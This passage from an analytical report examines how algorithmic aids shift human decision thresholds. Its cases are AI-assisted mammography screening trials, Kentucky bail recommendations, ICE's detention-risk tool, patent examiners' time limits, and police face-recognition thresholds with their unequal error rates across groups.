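Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may reduce false recalls by making radiologists less inclined to flag a tagged examination, but the raw counts don't support this. Among women whose examinations the software tagged as normal, radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 in the AI group and 10.8 per 1,000 in the control group, where nobody saw the tags. These rates are unadjusted, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups in different proportions. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the AI viewer, so the tag's effect on thresholds is still unclear.

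The overall recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The cancer detection rate was higher with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 against 5.7. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the recall rate was also higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for every examination tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, because the AI viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for much of the study and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone's annotations were in the same program. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the tag and for which radiologists had read the case, giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. Several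 alternative methods gave similar results. Even so, the correction reversed the direction of the result, which therefore deserves more caution than a randomised comparison that needed no correction.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of leaving the tagged examinations unread. Recall would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection still almost 17% higher. Within the AI group, leaving these examinations unread would have avoided 1,885 false recalls and lost 20 cancers, or about 94 false recalls avoided for each cancer lost. This is well above the ratio of 32 false recalls per cancer implied by the NICE guideline, which favours leaving them unread, but a programme that considers a missed cancer worse than 94 false recalls should keep reading them. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would treat the remaining examinations as before. Cancers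 would be about two and a half times as common among these, and the laboratory experiments and the theory of triage both give reason to doubt that radiologists' thresholds would stay the same.

Detecting some of the additional cancers in these studies may not have been a clear benefit. Carcinoma in situ, an abnormality confined to the milk ducts, counts as a hit, although some cases would never have harmed the woman. In PRAIM, its detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the smaller proportional rise in invasive cancers could have been chance. The older US software also shifted detection towards carcinoma in situ. In MASAI, however, invasive cancers accounted for most of the increase, and radiologists found no more low-grade carcinoma in situ with AI than without. An aid that makes radiologists recall women for fainter signs can therefore raise the hit rate and the PPV even if some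 of the added hits are not useful, because neither measure separates harmful growths from harmless ones.

### Why recall rises in one programme and falls in another

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled six comparisons of recall with and without AI. A ratio below 1 means that radiologists recalled fewer women when using AI.

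| Programme | Recall ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| US practice using three-dimensional mammograms | 0.79 | 0.70–0.89 |
| Denmark | 0.80 | 0.74–0.85 |
| PRAIM, Germany | 0.97 | 0.94–1.02 |
| Second comparison using three-dimensional mammograms | 1.00 | 0.80–1.30 |
| MASAI, Sweden | 1.08 | 0.99–1.17 |
| Spain | 1.13 | 1.02–1.26 |
| Pooled | 0.95 | 0.81–1.12 |

The pooled recall ratio of 0.95 describes none of these programmes well. About 91% of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than chance, so a hospital that expected a 5% fall in recalls could easily get a 20% fall or a 13% rise. The ratio also includes recalled women who had cancer, so it doesn't isolate the change in false positives. In MASAI, recall rose by 8% but false positives rose by only 1%.

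Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that whether recall rises or falls depends on where a programme sets its triage cut-off and how it settles disagreements between radiologists and AI, "not on the algorithm". Their review doesn't test this, because it doesn't group recall ratios by cut-off or by rule for disagreements, and six studies would hardly be enough to do so. The programmes also differed in country, software, type of image and number of readers. The results from Denmark, Spain and the US practice compare periods before and after AI was introduced, so any other change over the same time could also have affected them.

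The Spanish result fits their explanation. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study, probably the same one, in which two readers still read every examination after AI was added. Nothing offset the additional flags there, whereas MASAI removed a reader when it added AI. Differences in how strict the programmes were before AI are a less promising explanation. Without AI, radiologists recalled about 1.9% of women in MASAI, 3.8% in PRAIM and, for ordinary mammograms, 6.2% in the Spanish study. If AI pulled every programme towards a common threshold, recall should have fallen most in Spain, but it rose there.

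The algorithm must still matter, because a more discriminating one produces fewer false alarms at any given hit rate, leaving radiologists fewer to dismiss. But the same algorithm can raise or lower the recall rate depending on how a programme uses it, and two bodies of evidence support this directly.

### Who gets believed in a consensus meeting

The first is ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each of about 55,000 mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and Lunit's software acted as a third reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. If any of the three flagged a case, a consensus panel of two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because the trial recorded each reader's flags, the researchers could see how the panel treated the cases each reader had flagged.

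Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the counts, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the rates for every combination. The last two columns are derived from these counts and rates.

| Flagged by | Share recalled | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 100 flagged | False recalls per cancer found |
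|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 | 28 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 | 39 |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 | 3 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 | 2 |

The panel recalled women flagged by a single radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, yet it found half as many cancers per 100 flags from the radiologist. It recalled 57% of women flagged by two radiologists, very few of whom had cancer, but only 39% of women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, among whom cancer was about seven times as common.

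The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence when the AI had flagged the case, but the PPV doesn't show where its threshold lay, because the 19 cancers among the AI-only recalls may have been easy to see once somebody pointed to them. The researchers offer another explanation, that the signs on images flagged only by AI were harder for radiologists to see. A panel that can't see what the software detected would dismiss the case even if it trusted the software as much as a colleague. Feedback about the AI's record might reduce distrust, but if the panel couldn't see the signs, the remedy would be either better displays or a rule that some scores lead to recall whatever the panel sees.

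The figures for cancers found are also minimums. The panel sent home 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and 1,595 whom only one radiologist had flagged, and follow-up data on how many of them had cancer are not yet available. Until they are, it is unclear whether the panel was too strict with the AI or rightly sceptical, but a rough calculation suggests that it wasn't wrong to send most of the AI-flagged women home. About 61 of the 1,800 would need to have had cancer for recalling them all to match the PPV of recalls prompted by one radiologist (3.4%). In MASAI's control group, which was about the same size as the whole of ScreenTrustCAD, roughly 93 cancers surfaced between screening rounds, and it is unlikely that two-thirds of such cancers were in this small group. A somewhat lower threshold for recalling the women with the highest AI scores could still have been worthwhile.

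The trial shows how much the handling of disagreements matters. If the panel had recalled AI-only cases as readily as cases flagged by one radiologist, it would have recalled 181 more women, on top of 1,348 in the whole trial, with the same software and cut-off. Eisemann and colleagues report that replacing one radiologist with the AI reduced recall by 4% in the trial's main analysis. That reduction was small enough to depend on the panel dismissing 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged.

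If radiologists come to trust the software more, perhaps because they learn that its recalls have a higher PPV than their own, recall would rise without anyone changing a setting. In MASAI, the gain in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think this difference may reflect growing trust as radiologists saw the results of their recalls.

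### One cut-off on three machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used a commercial program to score 22,673 mammograms from 0 to 100. The mammograms came from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The researchers first applied the single cut-off, 23, that worked best for all the images together, and then looked for the best cut-off for each machine. The d′ and c in the table come from the rates at the cut-off of 23.

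| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged at a cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Hit rate | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| False-positive rate | 23.1% | 4.6% | 22.4% |
| d′ | 2.05 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| c | −0.29 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Best cut-off for the machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Share flagged at that cut-off | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

At a cut-off of 23, the software separated cancers from healthy cases about equally well on all three machines, but the cut-off was far stricter for Philips images because the software gave them lower scores. The median score for women with cancer detected at screening was 28 on Philips images and about 75 on the others. Each screening site had one machine at a time, so a woman's chance of being flagged would have depended on where she lived.

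Blum and colleagues judge that the software performed poorly on the Philips machine even with its own cut-off, and they raise the possibility of not using it there. Only 35 women with cancer had Philips mammograms, too few to be confident in that judgement. At the separate cut-offs, d′ was 2.15 for Philips, 2.32 for Siemens and 2.27 for GE, differences that could easily be due to chance. The case for separate cut-offs is much stronger. They reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without missing any more cancers, although the researchers chose and tested them on the same images, which makes the result look better than it should.

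The method of choosing the cut-offs also implied a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Blum and colleagues maximised the Youden index, which amounts to maximising the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, with equal weight on each. Only 130 of the 22,673 women had cancer, so by the formula for the best threshold, equal weight means treating one missed cancer as being as bad as about 173 false positives. The NICE guideline implies a ratio of 32. A programme that used the Youden cut-off for recall would adopt the ratio of 173 even if it never discussed it.

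In these retrospective simulations, no radiologist saw the scores. In a clinic, the problem would also affect how radiologists interpret them. A radiologist who has learned from Siemens images that a score of 25 usually does not indicate cancer would be wrong to dismiss the same score on a Philips image, where it is close to the typical score for a cancer.

Cut-offs can also go out of date. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK regional programme in which the vendor's preset cut-off led to a recall rate of 48.3%, presumably counting the software's own flags and not women actually called back. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. After the mammography machines received a software upgrade, the rate roughly tripled, although the AI and its cut-off were unchanged. A hospital that monitored only its AI supplier's updates would not have expected the increase.

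### Trials under way

Only one randomised trial of modern AI in mammography screening had reported results by the end of 2025, according to Ciurescu and colleagues, who list others in progress in Norway (150,000 women), the United States (400,000) and Czechia (8,000). The United Kingdom has since started a larger trial called EDITH. It has a budget of £10 million and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun.

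*英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), citing a University of Cambridge statement, reports that at least one radiologist will read every mammogram in the EDITH trial. If the results are good, some mammograms may need only one radiologist instead of two. With 30 sites taking part, the trial could show whether false positives stay level outside a small group of experienced Swedish readers. To explain the result, the researchers would need to publish what each radiologist and the software flagged before any discussion, and the cut-off used on each machine.

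## Natural experiments in courts, immigration detention and patent offices

MASAI changed several features of screening at once, so nobody can tell which one kept false positives level. Occasionally a government changes one feature of a tool on a known date and leaves most others alone. If decisions then jump for the cases the change affects, but not for other cases the same people handle, the change probably caused the jump. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Unlike the laboratory experiments and reader studies, it records real decisions by people who may be blamed for them.

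### A recommendation added to an old score

Judges in Kentucky usually decide on bail over the phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee describes the person and the alleged offence, and the judge takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, which is the flag in this case. From March 2011, court staff scored every defendant with the same 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction added two. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the score.

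Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in state law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The law, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The scoring stayed the same until mid-2013. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk".

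The legislature's cut-off was much more lenient than the judges' own. The law recommended leniency for scores below 14, the low and moderate risk levels, which covered about 90% of cases. Judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the law would have needed a cut-off of 4, which the same 12 questions could also have supported.

Albright made two comparisons, using more than 130,000 cases. The first, a difference-in-differences design, tracks low- and moderate-risk cases before and after the law, using high-risk cases as a guide to what would have happened without a recommendation. The rate of lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 to 16 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

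The second comparison is limited to defendants near the cut-off. After the law, those who scored 13 got a recommendation and those who scored 14 did not, although their predicted risks were almost the same. The chance of a lenient decision was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cut-off. But defendants on either side also differed in their risk label and in how often they had a felony record, and these differences had already produced a gap of 6.5 points before the law. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient decisions for defendants who scored 14.

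The last column of the table expresses each change as a shift in the judges' cut-off, in standard deviations, assuming the evidence within each group follows a bell curve.

| Cases | Lenient before | Rise | Relative rise | Shift in cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | 50% | 0.40 |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 points | 25% | 0.41 |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 points | 60% | 0.34 |
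| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% | 14.7 points | 22% | 0.45 |
| Second comparison, at the cut-off | 16% | 6.2 points | 40% | 0.23 |

The relative increases in the first four rows vary almost threefold, but the shifts in the cut-off are all close to 0.4. Judges seem to have raised their threshold for money bail by a similar amount whether a defendant's score was high or low.

### Correcting for judges who had ignored the scores

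The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the change could therefore have come from judges hearing the level in cases where they would not have heard it before. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If judges reacted to the label the same way whenever they heard it, they had been hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% in lenient decisions for marginal cases.

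The lower end of that range is uncertain because it depends on the 80% figure, which is based on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had heard the level in only half of the earlier cases, the same equations would put the lower end at zero. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is also small enough to be due to chance. If it is, nearly all judges may have been using the levels, and the effect would be the full 6.2 points.

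A simpler check is more reassuring. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges learned almost nothing new from the words "low risk". The rate of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have altered the mix of people in jail, so Albright removed those offences from the data.

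### Who takes the blame

Albright explains the results with a model of a judge who cares about her reputation. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's example, the public sees her mistakes only when someone she releases commits misconduct, meaning a crime or a missed court date. She sets money bail when

P(misconduct if released) / P(jail if she sets bail) > cost of jailing / cost of visible misconduct.

Suppose half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and the judge minds visible misconduct four times as much as jailing someone. She then sets money bail when the risk of misconduct exceeds 12.5%. If a recommendation to release removes a third of her blame for misconduct, that threshold rises to about 19%. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge faces an extra penalty for ignoring advice, while in Albright's model she faces a smaller penalty when she follows it.

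The large jump after the law counts against the theory that recommendations matter only as information, because most judges already knew the risk levels. The similar shifts across score groups also fit a change in the consequences of errors. In the standard formula, such a change moves c by the same distance at any prevalence, as long as d′ is the same.

The same pattern could have other causes. Judges may have obeyed the legislature, or it may have persuaded them that jailing people before trial does more harm than they had thought. They may also have preferred the decision that required no explanation, although the explanation was only a few words. The lack of change in high-risk cases rules out a general shift toward leniency, but it does not rule out any of these causes.

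Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the Kentucky law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

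*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions while they dealt with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge has made up her mind before she cites the score, the score has not shifted her decision threshold.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The Kentucky result is compatible with a fall in money bail decisions there, since some defendants pay their bail and judges can reconsider it if a defendant is still in jail after 24 hours. Albright measured decisions but not misconduct, so the study can't show how many missed cases the state accepted in exchange for fewer false positives.

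### Judges before an election

A cleaner test of the liability account would vary the blame that decision-makers face while keeping the recommendation the same, and elections come close to doing this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who used a risk tool and faced competitive partisan elections. Their online appendix covers 38,953 hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the people it recommended detaining and 88% of those it recommended releasing.

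Just before the election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants when the tool recommended it. They went back to normal soon afterwards. They may have followed the tool more closely because a visible mistake could do them more harm before the election. Better advice can't explain the change, because the tool had no better information in those months.

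But the judges might have become harsher towards high-risk defendants even without a tool. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to study judges who faced an election but received no recommendations, or compare defendants of nearly equal risk on either side of the tool's cut-off. The result is also based on 17 judges and a single election year.

Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct and concluded that scrutiny of this kind doesn't make judges use the tool more effectively. Their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), gave reason to expect an improvement, because it found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. However, a real improvement could have been too small to detect. If judges detained ten more of every hundred people whom the tool recommended detaining, they would detain two more of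 every hundred defendants. Even if a third of these additional detainees would otherwise have offended, misconduct would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. The 17 judges together heard about 865 cases a quarter, so chance alone would often move the rate by more than that.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people while courts decide whether to deport them. Since 2013 its officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment, which rates a person's danger to the public and risk of flight and recommends what to do. The officer records whether he agrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision, which counts as a flag if the person is detained.

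Until 5 June 2017 the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but after that date it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change and found that release, including release on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. On the scale used for Kentucky, a rise in detention from 90% to 95% means that the threshold for detention fell by 0.36 standard deviations. This shift is nearly as large as the one among Kentucky's judges and in the opposite direction, although only about five people in every hundred got a different decision.

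ICE staff kept their formal powers. In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, a spokesperson said that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". Hausman reports that before the update, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Most releases must therefore have come from cases in which the tool recommended release or referred the person to a supervisor. The update eliminated release recommendations and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

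Officers departed from detention recommendations slightly more often than before, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did so to release someone. The officers' own threshold and the effective threshold of the whole process therefore moved by different amounts, and data on final decisions alone would not have shown this difference.

Judges reject advice to detain far more often than ICE officers do. In the election study, judges released two-thirds of the people their tool recommended detaining. ICE released about 3% (11,754 of 339,478 people) in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, according to inspector general's figures reported by HSToday. Hausman suggests that ICE officers follow the tool so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. Audits may also push officers to document releases against the tool's advice better, or to make fewer of them. The inspector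 general examined a sample of people released against that advice and found that staff had not given sufficient justification in 71% of the records.

### Officers had already moved

The timing of the update makes the direction of cause less clear. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined the agency's records for the New York City area. For people whom the tool rated a low risk to public safety, staff disagreement with its recommendations rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, while the tool could still recommend release. Disagreement fell in June, after the tool had stopped recommending release. Staff had already received enforcement memoranda in February directing them to treat all immigration violations alike. According to Defense One (2018), the homeland security department told journalists that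 it removed the release option to align the agency's processes with a presidential order on border security and immigration enforcement.

Officers had been influencing the tool for years. ICE evaluated it partly by how often staff overrode it, so its designers had a reason to make it agree with the officers. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the software. Officers disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones, and the agency edited the tool to reduce disagreement. Disagreement also varied with the mix of risks in each local office's caseload, even when the software stayed the same, and it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. ICE officers aren't elected, so fear of losing office can't explain the rise. Koulish and Calvo link it to the officers' political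 preferences, since the officers' union had endorsed one of the candidates.

This history doesn't overturn Hausman's estimate. A gradual drift in behaviour since February can't by itself produce a sudden drop on 5 June, and the starting rate of 10% already reflects the months in which officers were becoming stricter. But the update probably turned a practice that some officers had adopted into one that nearly all of them followed, and the estimate would also include the effect of any new instructions that went out with the update. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the same edit would halve releases in an agency whose staff and leaders wanted to release people.

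Hausman also can't separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of changes the agency made to the flight-risk scores at the same time. Albright's study is stronger on this point because Kentucky's scoring did not change.

An earlier change to the tool suggests that the options it offers do matter. In February 2015 it stopped recommending release on bond. Koulish and Evans count 559 people in the New York area whom ICE detained with the option of bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. ICE rewrote its enforcement priorities at the same time, so these figures are also an imperfect test of the tool's effect.

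### Half the time for each application

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers have to work faster comes from the US patent office, where no decision support system was involved. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion cuts the time allotted by 10–15%, because senior staff are expected to work faster. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allotted time falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 to 23.4 hours at grade 14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better inventions.

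Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. The same examiner's grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

Patent law makes it quicker to grant an application than to reject it. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who wants to reject one must find and explain a reason, and an examiner who runs out of time must grant the patent. A notice of allowance needs essentially no justification. Even a weak rejection takes longer to write, and the applicant can respond to it, which creates more work later. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected time pressure to push decisions toward granting, rather than add random errors in both directions.

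Two findings fit that explanation. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer than rejecting it on any other ground, because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier publications. Between grades 7 and 14, the share of rejections that relied on obviousness fell by five percentage points from an average of 45%. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier publications cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less.

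In this report's terms, a rejection is the flag and an invalid application is the true case, so examiners with less time flagged fewer cases. To judge whether these examiners were letting invalid applications through, Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by grade 14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be granted in both Europe and Japan than patents granted by grade 7 examiners.

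The extra patents may have been very poor, as a rough calculation shows. If the grant rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of granted patents that succeed abroad falls from 50% to 43%, about 30 of every 100 applications are granted and also succeed abroad, both before and after the change. Almost none of the ten extra patents would therefore have succeeded abroad. Examiners would be wrongly rejecting as many good applications as before while catching fewer bad ones. By the standard formulas, that means a stricter threshold for rejection and a lower d′, as one would expect when examiners have less time and a default decision to rely on. These figures are only indicative, because the grant rates cover all applications and the foreign results cover only the minority submitted to all three offices.

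Besides changing examiners' hours, promotions to the two highest steps let them sign some or all of their own decisions, so they may be rejecting less because nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't give examiners this authority. Higher pay is an unlikely cause, since examiners also get raises within a grade and their grant rates don't keep rising there. The office also doesn't seem to promote examiners for granting more applications, because those who rose quickly tended to grant less.

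Separating the effect of promotion from that of experience is harder, because junior examiners often spend less than a year at each grade. Frakes and Wasserman warned the patent office in 2017 that doing so is very challenging statistically. Their best evidence comes from the senior grades, where examiners stay for years. Grant rates there jump at promotion and then decline, and by an examiner's ninth year at grade 14 they are more than five points lower than when she arrived. She may be learning to find grounds for rejection faster. If reviewers in other fields adapt in the same way, a study of the first few months after a speed-up would overstate its lasting effect.

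Their later paper, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2023), similarly concluded that current time limits lead examiners, at the margin, to grant low-quality patents on secondary features of drugs.

The patent results support the earlier prediction that time pressure favours whichever answer is quicker to justify. The same should hold for reviewers who use software, though the size of the effect may differ because an aid can reduce the work a decision takes as well as the time allowed for it. If a program searched earlier publications as well as an examiner does in ten hours, the office might be able to cut ten hours without granting more patents. The danger is that managers cut more time than the aid saves, which is hard to notice because throughput is easier to measure than decision quality.

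### Cost of error, available options and time

| | Kentucky bail | Immigration detention | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Probably the cost of a visible error | What the tool could recommend | Hours per application |
| What stayed the same | The risk scoring | Officers' formal authority | The legal standard |
| Flag | Money bail | Detention | Rejection |
| Change in flags | Down about 15 points | Up about 5 points | Down 10–19 points |
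| Shift in cut-off | Up 0.4 | Down 0.4 | Up 0.3–0.5 |
| Main rival explanation | Obedience to the legislature | A policy that officers were already following | Experience or lighter supervision |

The shifts are similar in size, but this may be a coincidence. The patent figure also includes the loss of discriminability, and the change in hours was spread over much of a career, whereas the other two changes happened overnight.

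The three mechanisms should appear differently in an institution's records. A change in the consequences of errors should affect cases at every level of risk and vary with public scrutiny, as detention did before the judges' election. When a tool can no longer recommend an option, the change should appear on the date of the update and be concentrated in the cases that used to get that recommendation. Time pressure should first reduce the flags that take the most work, as it did with obviousness. Several mechanisms can also operate together. ICE officers, for example, had fewer release recommendations to follow and had to justify any release that the tool advised against.

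These pressures call for different remedies. More time would probably lead patent examiners to make some of the rejections they now miss, and Frakes and Wasserman roughly estimate that giving every examiner as much time as the most junior ones get would save more in lawsuits than it cost in pay. More time would do little for an ICE officer whose supervisor is likely to overrule him, or for a judge worried about the next election.

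The changes also differed in how openly they were chosen. Kentucky's legislature wrote its cut-off into a public law. ICE made its change in software, and Hausman argues that agencies should be as open about such changes as about any other policy change. The patent office has kept largely the same schedule of hours per application since 1976, apart from adding two hours in 2010. It sets hours, not grant rates, but if Frakes and Wasserman are right, the schedule adds tens of thousands of patents a year.

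## Official documents and investigations in policing, insurance and military targeting

Few institutions disclose as much about their thresholds as Kentucky's legislature did. Outsiders learn about thresholds in police databases, insurance companies and armies mainly from test reports, inspections, lawsuits and leaks. These sources can reveal the setting an institution actually used, its managers' stated reasons for changing it, and how fast its staff worked. But they rarely include a comparison group, and they seldom establish which of the flagged people were true cases. Journalists also hear about troubling systems more often than about systems that work without problems.

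### A face search and its threshold

Police in the UK can use software to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes two human checks. A trained operator looks at the photographs the software returns and passes on any she thinks match. An investigating officer then reviews the possible match alongside the other evidence. Police are supposed to treat a match as intelligence to follow up, not as proof.

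The software scores each photograph by its similarity to the picture. It returns the highest-scoring photographs, up to a set number, and leaves out any that score below a face-match threshold. Without a threshold, every search would return somebody, even if police had never photographed the person they were looking for.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of the Cognitec program that the database uses. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, that London's Metropolitan Police had obtained in 2022 to test another program. It searched a test database of about 180,000 images 3,513 times for people whose photograph was in it and 3,914 times for people whose photograph was not. The laboratory counted a search of the second kind as a false positive if it returned anyone.

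The first three columns below come from the laboratory. The others show what the laboratory rates would produce in 1,000 searches if half were for people in the database.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate | True matches, of 500 | False positives, of 500 | Extra false positives per extra true match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 460 | 0 | – |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 487 | 1 | 0.04 |
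| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 495 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 498 | 66 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 499 | 163 | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 27 more people and adds almost no false positives. Lowering it below 0.80 finds hardly any more true matches and adds many false positives.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, have refused to tell journalists which threshold the police use. But the Home Office has said that, at the police's setting, the program returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in its database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate.

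### Unequal error rates at one setting

The laboratory also broke down its results by ethnicity, sex and age. This table gives some of them at three settings.

| | False-positive rate at 0.80 | False-positive rate at 0.85 | Hit rate at 0.80 | Hit rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
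| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

Unlike the mammography software in the Swiss study, the face software differs between groups in discriminability as well as threshold. By the standard formulas, at a setting of 0.80 it distinguishes Black women's faces less well than white women's (d′ of 3.8 versus 5.3), and its threshold is more lenient for Black women (c of −0.61 versus 0.45).

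The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and the figure for white people is based on a few false positives at most. Press reports gave a ratio of "almost 100 times" between Black and white women, but the true ratio could easily be half or double that.

A false match may make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database, even if they were nowhere near the crime, while the person police are searching for remains unidentified. The software mostly returns faces of the same sex and ethnicity as the one in the search picture, so each group's risk also depends on whom police search for. In a simulation with equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory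 matched the searches to the mix of people police arrest, Black women's share was 9% and white men's was 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group, but concentrates the remaining ones more heavily in the groups that already had the most. At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false matches, and the inequality was instead in the hit rate, with the software finding 98% of Asian people and 87% of Black people. Most people would probably prefer this inequality, because a missed match harms the investigation and victims of crime rather than an innocent person.

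### The higher threshold of autumn 2024

The public first saw these results in December 2025. Police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024, when they received the laboratory's review, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Home Office tests after a 2021 upgrade had already found that the software returned seven times as many correct matches as before but produced more false positives for women than for men.

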